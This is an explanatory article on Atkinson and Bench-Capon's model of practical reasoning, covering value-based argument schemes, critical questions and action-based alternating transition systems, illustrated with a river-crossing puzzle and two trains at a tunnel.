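# Atkinson and Bench-Capon's model of practical reasoning over alternating transition systems

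## Arguments about what to do

Practical reasoning is reasoning about what to do, as opposed to what to believe. Philosophers have discussed it since Aristotle, and computer scientists need an account of it for software agents, programs that choose and carry out actions on their own. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, published such an account in 2007, "Practical reasoning as presumptive argumentation using action based alternating transition systems", in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, someone offers a reason for an action, others challenge that reason, and the action is justified as long as the reason withstands the challenges. They define these reasons and challenges precisely in a formal model, a diagram of states joined by the actions of several agents.

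Bench-Capon studied philosophy and economics at Oxford and spent six years in the British civil service before moving into computing, where he worked on argumentation and on AI and law. He and Peter McBurney supervised Atkinson's doctorate. In Atkinson and Dunne's *A tribute to Trevor Bench-Capon (1953–2024)* (2024), Atkinson recalls that by 2006 Atkinson and Bench-Capon were looking for a more formal basis for their work, and that the idea of using transition systems was Atkinson's. Atkinson and Bench-Capon admit in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action* (2007) that they had until then produced arguments and challenges in a "rather ad hoc" way, with no underlying model on which to base them.

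Atkinson and Bench-Capon built the model on a template for arguments about action and a method for judging such arguments when they conflict, both from their earlier work. The template and the method are based on the view that practical reasoning differs in kind from reasoning about facts.

### Beliefs fit the world, actions change it

*Value-based Argumentation* (Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2021) uses the philosopher John Searle's notion of direction of fit to distinguish reasoning about what is true from reasoning about what to do. A belief has to fit the world. The world has only one actual history, so a question about the present or the past has a right answer, and people who disagree about it should be able to agree once they have all the information. Their wishes should not influence the answer. When agents act, they try to make the world fit their desires. Many futures are possible and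 people want different ones, so Searle concludes that perfectly rational agents with perfect information would still disagree about what to do.

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives a simple example in which one side wants higher taxes to promote equality and the other wants lower taxes to promote enterprise. Each side accepts the other's forecast of the effects, and both agree that equality and enterprise are good. They disagree only about which matters more. A philosopher who believes there is one correct ranking of the two goods would reply that one side must be mistaken. The formal model below can accommodate that view, since its user can choose to admit only one ranking.

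Aristotle presented practical reasoning as a kind of deduction, and an example from the philosopher Anthony Kenny shows why that is hard to maintain. I have to be in London at 4.15; the 2.30 train would get me there by then; so I will catch the 2.30. Both premises may be true and the traveller may still sensibly stay off the train. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, give three reasons:

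- There may be other means. An earlier train would leave a margin for delays.
- There may be other goals. Catching the train rules out whatever else the traveller could have done that afternoon, and some of it may matter more than being in London.
- There may be side effects, and these may be bad enough to make the traveller call off the journey.

Any one of these can defeat Kenny's argument, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever premises are added. Kenny's argument reasons backwards from a wanted result to an action that would produce it, so its strength depends on there being no better action.

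Searle considered a repair in which the agent wants a result "all things considered" and picks the best way of getting it, all things considered. He was not satisfied with it, because nobody can consider all things, and "best" presupposes a ranking of outcomes that people usually work out while deciding. Designers of software agents often avoid both problems by limiting what the agent has to work out. In the belief-desire-intention architecture, a standard design for such agents, the designer supplies a fixed library of plans and, typically, a utility function that scores the options. Atkinson and colleagues accept this as a practical solution for some systems. They object that the designer has then decided in advance which options the agent can consider and how it will compare them, while real deliberation can always turn up a new alternative or change someone's preferences.

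Atkinson and Bench-Capon prefer to treat Kenny's argument as presumptive, meaning that its conclusion stands until a relevant challenge succeeds. The reasoner can then act without having considered everything, and anyone who thinks of a new objection can reopen the question.

### From Walton's scheme to Atkinson's

The philosopher Douglas Walton had already described presumptive arguments in this way. An argument scheme, in his sense, is a template for a common kind of argument, with slots to fill in, and each scheme comes with critical questions, the standard challenges to arguments of that kind. His sufficient condition scheme for practical reasoning, from 1996, runs roughly as follows:

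> Agent *a* has the goal *G*.
> Doing *A* is enough for *a* to achieve *G*.
> Therefore *a* ought to do *A*.

Walton attached four critical questions to it:

1. Are there other ways of achieving *G*?
2. Is it possible to do *A*?
3. Does *a* have other goals that bear on the decision?
4. Does *A* have other consequences that bear on it?

Three of these questions correspond to the weaknesses in Kenny's argument, and question 2 adds a check that the action is possible. But they provide no way to use the answers. Suppose the traveller asks question 1 and finds a coach that also reaches London by 4.15. There are now two arguments of the same form, one for the train and one for the coach, and all their premises are true. The scheme gives no reason to prefer either, because the only thing it records about the trip's purpose is the goal, which both achieve. A rival goal raises the same difficulty,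 because question 3 identifies it without indicating how much it matters. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that the reasoner has to ask why anyone wants the goal.

The word "goal" also covers several things, which Atkinson and colleagues illustrate with a second train journey. A traveller in Liverpool has a friend in London who is about to leave for Australia indefinitely, and the 1.30 train arrives at 4.15, just in time to catch him. Asked why they are taking the train, the traveller could answer that they want to be in London before 4.30, that they want to see the friend before he goes, or that friendship requires a proper goodbye. Each answer allows different alternatives. If the point is to be in London, the traveller could drive. If the point is to see the friend, they could meet him at Heathrow instead. If friendship is what matters, a telephone call and an apology might be enough.

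Atkinson's scheme therefore gives each of these its own slot. In circumstances R, an agent should do action A, because A will bring about new circumstances S; S realises a goal G; and G promotes a value V. For the farewell the slots might read:

| Slot | Content |
|---|---|
| Circumstances R | The traveller is in Liverpool; the friend is in London and about to emigrate |
| Action A | Catch the 1.30 train |
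| New circumstances S | The traveller is in London, has paid the fare, and meets the friend |
| Goal G | The two meet before the friend leaves |
| Value V | Friendship |

S includes everything that is true after the action, even things the traveller would rather avoid, such as the cost of the ticket. G is the feature of S that the traveller acts to bring about, and V is the reason that feature is worth having. Atkinson and colleagues point out that two people can pursue the same goal for the sake of different values, so a value is more than a bigger or more distant goal. Atkinson and Wyner (2013) note in *The Value of Values* that values also carry over from one situation to the next, and their stock example is the French motto of liberty, equality and fraternity. More ordinary aspirations, such as comfort and excitement, also count. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do not give a fixed list of values.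 They treat choosing the relevant ones as part of setting up each problem, which makes the scheme easy to apply but leaves a good deal to the person setting it up.

Separating the parts of the scheme is useful because people rarely state all of them. One argument in 2003 was that "we should invade Iraq to depose Saddam". Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2004), in *Justifying Practical Reasoning*, observe that someone who replies that Saddam has no weapons of mass destruction is guessing at the goal. If the speaker had other reasons for wanting Saddam gone, the reply doesn't address them. A critic who uses the scheme can see which parts are missing and ask for them.

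The scheme also has a negative form, set out in Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2007 conference paper, in which the agent should not do A in circumstances R because A would lead to a state with some feature that demotes a value. A partner who objects that the fare would use up the rent money is using this form, with financial security as the value. Both forms support only a presumptive conclusion. Atkinson originally listed sixteen critical questions in place of Walton's four, and the 2007 work added a seventeenth, about what other agents might do.

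### Audiences and successful attacks

Once several people have filled in the scheme, someone has to judge the resulting arguments together. The usual starting point is the abstract argumentation framework that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995. It consists of a set of arguments and a record of which attacks which, ignoring their content. A set of arguments is admissible if no member attacks another and its members attack every outside argument that attacks one of them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. It represents a position that someone could consistently hold and defend.

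In Dung's framework, an attack always succeeds unless something defeats the attacker. This suits factual disputes better than practical ones. When two arguments attack each other, each forms a preferred extension by itself, and the framework gives no basis for choosing between them. To supply one, Bench-Capon drew on the work of Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who held that the acceptability of an argument depends partly on its audience.

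His value-based argumentation framework, or VAF, has five components, ⟨*Ar*, *att*, *V*, *val*, *P*⟩. *Ar* is a finite set of arguments and *att* the attacks among them, as in Dung; no argument attacks itself. *V* is a set of values, *val* assigns one value to each argument, and *P* is a set of audiences, each represented by an ordering of the values. An argument built with Atkinson's scheme already names its value, so it can go straight into such a framework. The central definition separates attack from defeat:

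> *x* defeats *y* for an audience if *x* attacks *y* and the audience does not prefer *val*(*y*) to *val*(*x*).

An attack therefore fails only when the audience prefers the attacked argument's value to the attacker's. It succeeds even when both arguments have the same value or the audience has no preference between their values. After deleting the failed attacks, the reasoner can apply Dung's definitions to the remaining arguments and attacks.

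In an example from Atkinson and Bench-Capon's chapter, Sarah and Jeremy each have enough money for a holiday or a new car, but not for both. *H* is the argument for the holiday, with leisure as its value, and *C* is the argument for the car, with the pleasure of driving as its value. Each argument attacks the other. Sarah ranks leisure higher and can make do with her old car, so for her *C*'s attack on *H* fails, *H*'s attack on *C* succeeds, and she accepts *H* alone. Jeremy is a car enthusiast with the opposite ranking, so he accepts *C* alone. Neither has made a mistake, and both can see that they disagree because they rank the two values differently.

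The result changes if *C* attacks *H* but *H* does not attack *C*. Jeremy still accepts *C* and rejects *H*. For Sarah the attack fails, so she accepts both arguments, although she cannot afford both the car and the holiday. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, read such a pair as "even though *y*, I will accept *x*". Sarah grants that there is a good case for the car and goes on holiday anyway. To find out what to do, they discard any accepted argument whose attack fails, which leaves Sarah with *H*.

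Bench-Capon proved that an audience has exactly one preferred extension, which is non-empty, if no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value. Bench-Capon and colleagues spell out the further condition that the audience must rank all the values in a single order, leaving no pair unranked. A cycle that contains at least two values must then include an attack from a lower-ranked value on a higher-ranked one, and that attack fails, which breaks the cycle. Once every cycle is broken, some arguments have no attackers left. The reasoner accepts those, discards the arguments they defeat, and repeats this until no arguments remain. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of arguments and attacks.

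Both conditions matter. If Sarah had no preference between leisure and driving, both attacks would succeed and she would again have Dung's two extensions. The ban on single-value cycles is demanding because the choices that produce them are common. For example, the arguments for taking the train and the coach to the same farewell form such a cycle, since each option excludes the other and both promote friendship, so a ranking of values cannot settle the choice. Bench-Capon regards a single-value cycle as a sign of flawed reasoning, or as a dilemma to resolve before anyone puts the arguments forward.

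Where the conditions hold, a VAF can also reveal agreement between people with opposed values. Bench-Capon's main example comes from a debate in moral philosophy. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own and takes some from the house of Carla, another diabetic. Argument *A*, which promotes life, is that Hal may do this to save himself. Argument *B*, which promotes property, attacks *A* by claiming that Hal infringes Carla's rights. Argument *C*, which also promotes property, attacks *B* by claiming that Hal has not infringed her rights if he compensates her. An audience accepts *A* and *C* whichever value it ranks first. Bench-Capon calls such arguments objectively acceptable, and calls an argument subjectively acceptable if it is accepted under some rankings but not others.

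A further argument, *D*, is that Hal need not compensate Carla, because nobody should die for being too poor to pay. It promotes life and attacks *C*. An audience that puts life first accepts *A*, *B* and *D*, while one that puts property first accepts *A*, *C* and *D*. The two audiences disagree about compensation because they rank the values differently, but both accept that Hal may take the insulin. In Dung's framework, however, *D* would defeat *C*, and *B* would then defeat *A*. An audience should not be able to dismiss facts by preferring something else, so Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every audience must rank first.

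Searle's point about preferences still stands, however. If people discover their rankings by deliberating, a method that needs a complete ranking at the outset requires part of the answer in advance. Bench-Capon and colleagues respond with a dialogue that produces the ranking as it goes. The reasoner first marks some arguments to accept and others to reject. An opponent points out attacks, and a proponent meets them by introducing further arguments or declaring that one value outranks another. If the proponent succeeds, the dialogue produces a defensible set of arguments and the preferences it requires. Starting from the conclusions one would like invites rationalisation, but the need for consistency limits it. A preference declared to save one argument applies to all the others, and the attempt fails if the declared preferences contradict each other.

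## How states, actions, goals and values are modelled

To fill in Atkinson's scheme, a reasoner must know which actions are possible, where each would lead, and which values each would promote or demote. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take all of this from an action-based alternating transition system (AATS) extended with values.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the model with an old puzzle. A farmer coming home from market with a chicken, a bag of seeds and a dog has to cross a river in a boat that holds only him and one of the three. Without the farmer there, the chicken will eat the seeds and the dog will eat the chicken.

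### States and joint actions

The AATS comes from research on rules for groups of software agents. Wooldridge and van der Hoek (2005) used it in *On obligations and normative ability* to describe what agents can physically do before any rules restrict them. It belongs to a family of models for alternating-time temporal logic, which is used to reason about what groups of agents can bring about. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge (2005) say in *A Logic for Strategic Reasoning* that the AATS is equivalent to the usual models for most purposes, but they prefer it because it represents actions and their preconditions explicitly. This also makes it convenient for practical reasoning, where an argument for an action has to specify that action.

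With *n* agents, an AATS has *n* + 7 components, ⟨*Q*, *q*₀, *Ag*, *Ac*₁, …, *Ac*ₙ, ρ, τ, Φ, π⟩:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the river crossing |
|---|---|---|
| *Q* | A finite set of states | Arrangements of the boat and cargo, some with the chicken or seeds already eaten |
| *q*₀ | The initial state | Everything is on the starting bank |
| *Ag* | A finite set of agents | The farmer, the dog and the chicken |
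| *Ac*ᵢ | The actions of agent *i*; no action belongs to two agents | The farmer can row the dog across; the dog can eat the chicken |
| ρ | The precondition function: ρ(α) is the set of states in which action α is possible | The farmer can row the seeds only when they are on the same bank as the boat |
| τ | The transition function: τ(*q*, *j*) is the state that results from joint action *j* in state *q* | Rowing the chicken from *q*₀ puts the chicken and the boat on the far bank |
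| Φ | A finite set of atomic propositions, the basic facts that can be true or false | "The chicken is on the far bank" |
| π | The interpretation function: π(*q*) is the set of propositions true in *q* | That proposition is not in π(*q*₀) |

A joint action *j* consists of one action by each agent, all performed at the same time, and *j*ⁱ is agent *i*'s part of it. The agents need not be co-operating, and doing nothing counts as an action. The definition by van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge also requires that every agent has at least one possible action in every state, and that a joint action is possible exactly when each agent's part of it is. Some joint actions are impossible in some states, so τ is a partial function, undefined in those cases.

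Transitions have to be joint actions because the result of one agent's action often depends on what the others do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems* gives the example of two trains, one eastbound and one westbound, that share a single track through a tunnel. Each train is away from the tunnel, waiting to enter or inside it, which gives nine states. Each can move or stay still, which gives four joint actions. When both are waiting and the eastbound train moves, it enters the tunnel safely if the other stays still, but they crash if the other moves too. The eastbound train's action therefore appears on two different transitions from the same state. After a crash, the only joint action left is for both trains to do nothing.

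Once every agent's action is fixed, τ gives exactly one result. *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim, 2016) suggests that modellers can represent chance by adding an agent called "nature", whose action selects the outcome. A coin toss then becomes a joint action of the person tossing and nature, but the AATS has no component for the probability of each of nature's actions. The number of joint actions also grows quickly as agents are added, and ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 of them.

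### Adding values to the transitions

The original AATS has no values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon add two components and call the result an AATS+V:

- *V* is a finite, non-empty set of values.
- δ : *Q* × *Q* × *V* → {+, −, =} is the valuation function. δ(*q*ₓ, *q*ᵧ, *v*) is + if going from *q*ₓ to *q*ᵧ promotes value *v*, − if it demotes *v*, and = if it does neither.

Values are therefore attached to changes between states. A farmer who has the seeds both before and after a crossing promotes no value by keeping them, while one who loses them demotes a value. δ gives only the direction of the effect, so losing one seed and losing the whole bag would both count as −.

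In their 2007 conference paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give each agent *i* a set of values *Av*ᵢ, drawn from *V*, which may overlap with other agents' sets. In the train example, they record a transition's effects on values separately for each train. When both trains enter the tunnel, the transition promotes progress and demotes safety for each train. An eastbound train that considers only effects on itself can then ignore the labels for the westbound train.

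With these components, each line of Atkinson's scheme has a formal counterpart:

| Wording | Formal condition |
|---|---|
| In circumstances R | The initial state *q*₀ is *q*ₓ, a member of *Q* |
| agent *i* should do action A | Agent *i* should participate in joint action *j*ₙ, where *j*ₙⁱ = αᵢ |
| to bring about new circumstances S | τ(*q*ₓ, *j*ₙ) = *q*ᵧ |
| which realise goal G | Some proposition *p*ₐ is true in *q*ᵧ and false in *q*ₓ, or false in *q*ᵧ and true in *q*ₓ |
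| which promotes value V | For some *v*ᵤ in *Av*ᵢ, δ(*q*ₓ, *q*ᵧ, *v*ᵤ) = + |

For example, the farmer first crosses with the chicken. In *q*ₓ, everything is on the starting bank, and in *q*ᵧ, the chicken and the boat are on the far bank. *p*ₐ is "the chicken is on the far bank", and the value is progress. The conference paper has only the first half of the goal condition, in which the action makes something true. The 2021 chapter adds the second half, so that getting rid of something unwanted also counts as a goal.

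In the argument scheme's wording, the agent should do A, but in the formal version it should participate in a joint action, of which it controls only its own part. For example, a train can decide to move, but it cannot decide that the other train will stay still. The seventeenth critical question arises from this gap.

The formal conditions also depart from the scheme's wording in how they link goal and value. In the wording, the goal promotes the value, but δ takes two whole states as its arguments, not *p*ₐ. When the farmer rows the dog across, the transition promotes friendship and also changes the position of the boat. The formal conditions would therefore accept "the boat is on the far bank" as the goal that promotes friendship, and only the good sense of whoever fills in the scheme rules this out. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's later work on richer goals makes the link explicit.

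### A public structure in place of private beliefs

In the belief-desire-intention architecture, an agent's reasons depend on beliefs and desires that other agents cannot inspect. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use the AATS partly because it is a public structure, so two agents who disagree can look at the same transition and ask whether it is possible, where it leads and how to label it. In the train example, both agents also have perfect information, so neither has to work out what the other believes, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon do not need a logic of knowledge and belief.

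In *The Long and Winding Road*, Bench-Capon later gave another reason for tying argument schemes to models. Bench-Capon objects that treating every scheme as a rule with a list of premises hides the different jobs the premises do and the different ways people challenge them, although it lets logicians analyse all schemes in the same way. Bench-Capon compares such rules to those in KARDIO, a medical system whose developers used a model of the heart to generate diagnostic rules. The rules are convenient for delivering conclusions, but someone who wants to reason about a heart needs the model. An AATS+V keeps the differences between premises visible, because a claim about consequences depends on τ and a claim about values depends on δ.

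Private beliefs still matter because they determine the AATS each agent builds. Two agents with different beliefs may start with different AATSs and have to settle on one before they can argue about what to do. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, because much of the information people might question is already in the AATS when the argument about action begins.

### Crossing the river

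Atkinson and Bench-Capon simplify the puzzle by assuming that the animals eat whenever they can. That leaves six joint actions:

- *j*₁: everyone does nothing.
- *j*₂: the farmer rows alone, and each animal eats what it can.
- *j*₃: the farmer rows the seeds, and the dog eats the chicken if it can.
- *j*₄: the farmer rows the dog, and the chicken eats the seeds if it can.
- *j*₅: the farmer rows the chicken, and the animals do nothing.
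- *j*₆: they all continue home, which is possible only once everything is across.

The farmer's two highest values, equal in rank, are keeping the chicken and keeping the seeds. Progress ranks next. Taking a possession to the far bank promotes progress, and returning to an earlier state demotes it. Bringing a possession back to the starting bank also demotes progress, but less. Since δ cannot express degrees of demotion, Atkinson and Bench-Capon give this lesser setback its own label, Pr, and rank it below progress. Friendship ranks last, and the farmer promotes it by travelling with the dog.

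The table shows how the farmer gets across. Each state lists what is on each bank, starting bank first, and the letters stand for the boat, chicken, dog and seeds. (The chapter calls the first list the right bank, but it must be the left, because the farmer is travelling to the right.) The farmer is always with the boat. The table omits doing nothing, which is possible in every state and always demotes progress because it repeats the state.

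| State | Options and their effects | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| [BCDS, –] | Alone: loses the chicken at least. Seeds: progress, but loses the chicken. Dog: progress and friendship, but loses the seeds. Chicken: progress | Row the chicken |
| [DS, BC] | Chicken back: repeats a state. Alone: neutral | Row alone |
| [BDS, C] | Alone: repeats a state. Seeds: progress. Dog: progress and friendship | Row the dog |
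| [S, BCD] | Alone: loses the chicken. Dog back: friendship, but repeats a state. Chicken back: returns an item | Row the chicken back |
| [BCS, D] | Alone: loses the seeds. Chicken: repeats a state. Seeds: progress | Row the seeds |
| [C, BDS] | Seeds back: repeats a state. Dog back: friendship, but returns an item. Alone: neutral | Row alone |
| [BC, DS] | Alone: repeats a state. Chicken: progress | Row the chicken |
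| [–, BCDS] | Continue home: progress | Continue home |

In the chapter, the farmer rejects rowing the seeds at the second state. "Seeds" must be a slip for "chicken", because the seeds are on the other bank at that point and rowing the chicken back is the move that would restore the initial state.

Rowing alone from the second state promotes nothing, so the positive scheme gives no argument for it. The farmer chooses it by using the negative scheme to eliminate the other two options. The fourth state is harder because every option has an objection to it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call rowing the chicken back "harmless", but by their own rules it demotes Pr. The farmer chooses it because the other options demote progress or lose the chicken, which he minds more.

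Rowing the chicken from the fifth state meets the condition for promoting progress, because it takes a possession to the far bank, and the condition for demoting progress, because it returns to an earlier state. δ allows only one label for each value, and Atkinson and Bench-Capon treat the move as a demotion.

The puzzle has two standard solutions, which diverge at the third state, where the farmer can take either the dog or the seeds next. Both moves make progress and neither loses anything, so a farmer who cared only about possessions and progress would have no reason to prefer one. Valuing friendship gives him a reason to take the dog next.

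Friendship breaks the tie between the two solutions only because the farmer considers one move at a time. Both solutions take seven crossings, and in both the dog is in the boat exactly once, on the third crossing if it goes before the seeds and on the fifth if it goes after them. A farmer who compared the complete solutions would find the same amount of friendship in each, so the tie would remain.

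### Whether the farmer looks ahead

Textbooks often use this puzzle to teach search, in which a program tries sequences of moves until it finds one that reaches the goal. Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude from their version that no look-ahead is needed, since the farmer can solve the puzzle by choosing the best move in each state. The choices in the table support this, but they depend on two features of the set-up that make much of the searching unnecessary.

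The penalty for repeating a state depends on the route so far, but δ takes only the two states at either end of a move. Suppose the farmer is at [C, BDS] and considers rowing the seeds back, which leads to [BCS, D]. If he took the dog first, he has already been in [BCS, D], so the move demotes progress. But if he took the seeds first, he has not been there, so the move only returns an item and demotes Pr. δ has to give the move the same labels in both cases, so the labels will be wrong in one of them.

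That error would not change the farmer's choice, because rowing alone is better on either route. The penalty is essential at [S, BCD], however, because without it bringing back the dog and bringing back the chicken would both demote Pr, and the farmer would choose the dog for the sake of friendship. The farmer would then row the dog over again, for progress and friendship, and keep ferrying it back and forth forever.

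A modeller could repair the definition by including in each state a record of the states already visited, but this would make the diagram much larger. A simpler remedy works for the most important move, bringing the dog back from [S, BCD], which can be given a fixed − for progress. This label is correct because every route to [S, BCD] on which nothing gets eaten passes through [BDS, C], so the move always repeats a state. But to know this, the modeller has to trace the routes beforehand, which is part of the search the farmer is supposed to do.

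The value order also ranks Pr below progress. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that repeating a state can never be progress, whereas returning an item may lead to a new state on the way to a solution. This ranking suits river-crossing puzzles and gets the farmer past the step where people usually get stuck. If returning an item counted as badly as repeating a state, friendship would again favour bringing back the dog. The farmer needs no foresight here because the modeller has already built it into the value order. Choosing the best next move could easily fail in a problem whose modeller did not know what kind of backward step might help. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later extended the scheme to look further ahead.

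### Actions that matter in themselves

People also do things for their own sake, such as swimming for pleasure rather than to get somewhere. δ cannot always represent this, because its inputs are states, not actions. In *Taking the Long View* (2014), Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Tom, who enjoys fishing, and Dick, who does not. If either man fishes while the other does nothing, the two of them end up with fish, but only Tom's fishing promotes pleasure. Both joint actions lead from the same state to the same state, so δ must give them the same label.

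The river crossing example avoids this difficulty by luck. Friendship also comes from the activity here, since the farmer enjoys the dog's company on the way. But rowing the dog across changes what is on each bank in a way that no other crossing does, so the states before and after are enough to identify the action.

To deal with cases like the fishing trip, Atkinson and Bench-Capon add a second valuation function:

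> ε : *J* × *V* → {+, −, =}

Here *J* is the set of joint actions, and ε(*j*, *v*) is the effect that performing *j* has on value *v*, whatever state results. Tom's fishing now gets + for pleasure, while Dick's does not. The full AATS+V has *n* + 10 components, and the last line of the scheme now requires that, for some value *v*ᵤ, either δ(*q*ₓ, *q*ᵧ, *v*ᵤ) or ε(*j*ₙ, *v*ᵤ) is +. (The paper prints ε(*j*ₙ, *q*ₓ), but its definition of ε requires the second input to be a value.) Atkinson and Bench-Capon note that both functions could return numbers instead of signs, to allow for degrees of promotion.

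The remedy is a little rigid, because ε does not depend on the state in which the action takes place. If Tom enjoys fishing, the model has him enjoy it as much in a thunderstorm as on a calm evening. A single function of the starting state, the joint action and the value could take the weather into account. It could also replace both δ and ε, because the starting state and the joint action together determine the next state.

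The two functions can also give opposite signs for the same value. Tom may enjoy fishing but catch a cold that spoils the rest of the week. In that case, ε gives + for pleasure and δ gives −, and the arguments for and against fishing form a single-value cycle.

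## How an argument for an action is challenged

Someone who warns Tom that he will catch a cold is asking one of Atkinson's critical questions, whether the action has a side effect that demotes the same value. In their 2007 conference paper, Atkinson and Bench-Capon sort the seventeen questions into three stages of reasoning. During problem formulation, the agents settle on the AATS+V they will use. During epistemic reasoning, they work out which of its states they are in and what the other agents will do. During action selection, they compare the arguments for and against each action. Courts follow a similar order, deciding what evidence to admit, then what the facts are, and then the points of law.

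### Agreeing on the problem

Eight questions belong to problem formulation. The numbers here and below are Atkinson and Bench-Capon's.

| No. | Question |
|---|---|
| 2 | Given the circumstances, does the action have the stated consequences? |
| 3 | Given the circumstances and consequences, will the action bring about the goal? |
| 4 | Does the goal promote the stated value? |
| 12 | Are the circumstances as described possible? |
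| 13 | Is the action possible? |
| 14 | Are the consequences as described possible? |
| 15 | Can the agent realise the goal? |
| 16 | Is the value a legitimate one? |

The Liverpool traveller plans to catch a train to London and say goodbye to the friend who is emigrating. A critic who objects that the train arrives too late is raising question 2, which applies when τ(*q*ₓ, *j*ₙ) is not *q*ᵧ, so the joint action leads to a different state from the one claimed. The objection that the two friends will only quarrel is question 4, and its formal condition is that δ(*q*ₓ, *q*ᵧ, *v*ᵤ) is not +. A critic can strengthen either challenge by adding what is true instead, for instance that the meeting would demote friendship.

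Question 3 is redundant in the formal model. Atkinson originally meant it for disagreements about what follows from the basic facts. A critic might accept that the traveller will reach London in time but deny that this amounts to meeting the friend. In an AATS every proposition is primitive, so "the two meet" is itself a basic fact that is either true or false in a state. A critic who denies it is claiming that the train leads to a different state, which question 2 already covers.

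Questions 12 to 16 arise when one agent's diagram contains something that the other's lacks. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, agent *i* describes each state with three propositions and agent *k* with two, so *i* has eight states and *k* has four. When *i* proposes an action to make the third proposition true, *k* can ask question 15, because that proposition appears in none of *k*'s states. *k* can likewise ask question 16 about a value that labels transitions only in *i*'s diagram. The agents disagree about what is relevant, and more evidence about their current situation would not settle the disagreement.

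### Agreeing on the facts

Two questions belong to epistemic reasoning:

| No. | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | Are the believed circumstances true? |
| 17 | Is the other agent guaranteed to do its part of the joint action? |

The formal condition for question 1 is that *q*₀ ≠ *q*ₓ and *q*₀ ∉ ρ(αᵢ), meaning that the agent is in a different state from the one it supposes and its action is impossible there. Requiring both makes the formal question narrower than its wording. Suppose the eastbound train is waiting at the tunnel and believes that the westbound train is away when it is inside. The eastbound train can move in either state, so its mistake does not meet the condition, although moving will cause a crash if the westbound train stays in the tunnel. Dropping the requirement that the action be impossible would make the formal question cover such mistakes.

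Question 17 exists because the transitions in an AATS are joint actions. Its condition is that *j*ₙⁱ = *j*ₘⁱ, *j*ₙ ≠ *j*ₘ and τ(*q*ₓ, *j*ₙ) ≠ τ(*q*ₓ, *j*ₘ). In other words, two joint actions include the same action by agent *i* but lead to different states, so *i* cannot determine the result alone. Atkinson had treated this as a case of question 2, since in both cases the critic says that the action may lead to a different state. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning* separates the two questions because they call for different replies. For example, a traveller going to meet a friend can produce a timetable if a critic doubts the arrival time, but has to explain why the friend would want to turn up if the critic doubts that the friend will.

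The condition is easy to meet, because it requires only that other agents could change the result. The 2021 chapter words the question more accurately: "Can others act so as to take us to a state other than S?" Someone defending the action can reply that the other possible results are also acceptable, or that the others will not act in that way. The second reply depends on what the others value, so agents who are supposed to be establishing facts may have to guess how someone else will choose. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others* (2016), count this as a significant problem with their method, because the reasoner has to make hard-to-justify assumptions about the beliefs, values and preferences of every other relevant agent.

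### Comparing the options

The remaining seven questions belong to action selection:

| No. | Question |
|---|---|
| 5 | Are there other ways of bringing about the same consequences? |
| 6 | Are there other ways of realising the same goal? |
| 7 | Are there other ways of promoting the same value? |
| 8 | Does the action have a side effect that demotes the value? |
| 9 | Does the action have a side effect that demotes some other value? |
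| 10 | Does the action promote some other value? |
| 11 | Does the action rule out another action that would promote some other value? |

The partner who worries about the rent money is asking question 9, which applies when the joint action leads from *q*ₓ to *q*ᵧ and δ(*q*ₓ, *q*ᵧ, *v*𝓌) is − for some value *v*𝓌 other than *v*ᵤ. Question 7 requires another joint action *j*ₘ that leads to a state *q*𝓏 for which δ(*q*ₓ, *q*𝓏, *v*ᵤ) is +. As written, this condition includes joint actions in which the agent does the same thing and only other agents act differently. For example, it counts the eastbound train entering the tunnel while the other train moves as an alternative to entering while the other stays still. The condition should also require that the agent's own action differs.

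Question 8 fitted awkwardly into the original formal model, because the argument needs δ to be + and the objection needs it to be − for the same value. Atkinson and Bench-Capon illustrate the question with two agents who label the same transition differently. After they added ε, a single agent could also raise the question, as in the example of Tom's cold.

Question 10 challenges the justification for an action but not the action itself. If the farmer rows the dog across to promote progress, a critic could point out that the trip also promotes friendship and suggest that this is the real reason. The farmer should row the dog across either way, but the reason matters when someone objects to the argument. The farmer ranks progress above friendship, so an objection that fails against an argument from progress may defeat an argument from friendship.

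By this stage the agents share a diagram, a current state and a view of what the others will do. Applying the argument scheme and critical questions to these produces the same arguments and objections for every agent. Atkinson and Bench-Capon note in *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others* (2016) that a program can find them with fairly simple queries to a database of the states, joint actions and transitions. The agents can then disagree only about how to rank the values. This ranking determines which attacks succeed in a value-based argumentation framework (VAF).

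This result depends on how much the agents have already agreed on. Whether a tax promotes equality and whether national pride is a legitimate value depend partly on what people care about, but the model treats both as part of problem formulation, under questions 4 and 16. People who cannot agree on the answers will never reach the point where they differ only in how they rank values.

### Two trains at a tunnel

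The train example comes from van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge's work on social laws, which restrict what agents may do in certain states to avoid a bad result or secure a good one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use it to ask what the trains would do without a law and whether they would obey one. The difficult state is *q*₅, in which both trains are waiting to enter the tunnel.

| Joint action | Eastbound | Westbound | Result | Effects on values |
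|---|---|---|---|---|
| *j*₀ | Stays | Stays | Both still waiting | None |
| *j*₁ | Stays | Moves | Westbound in the tunnel | Progress for westbound |
| *j*₂ | Moves | Stays | Eastbound in the tunnel | Progress for eastbound |
| *j*₃ | Moves | Moves | Crash | Progress for both, but demotes the safety of both |

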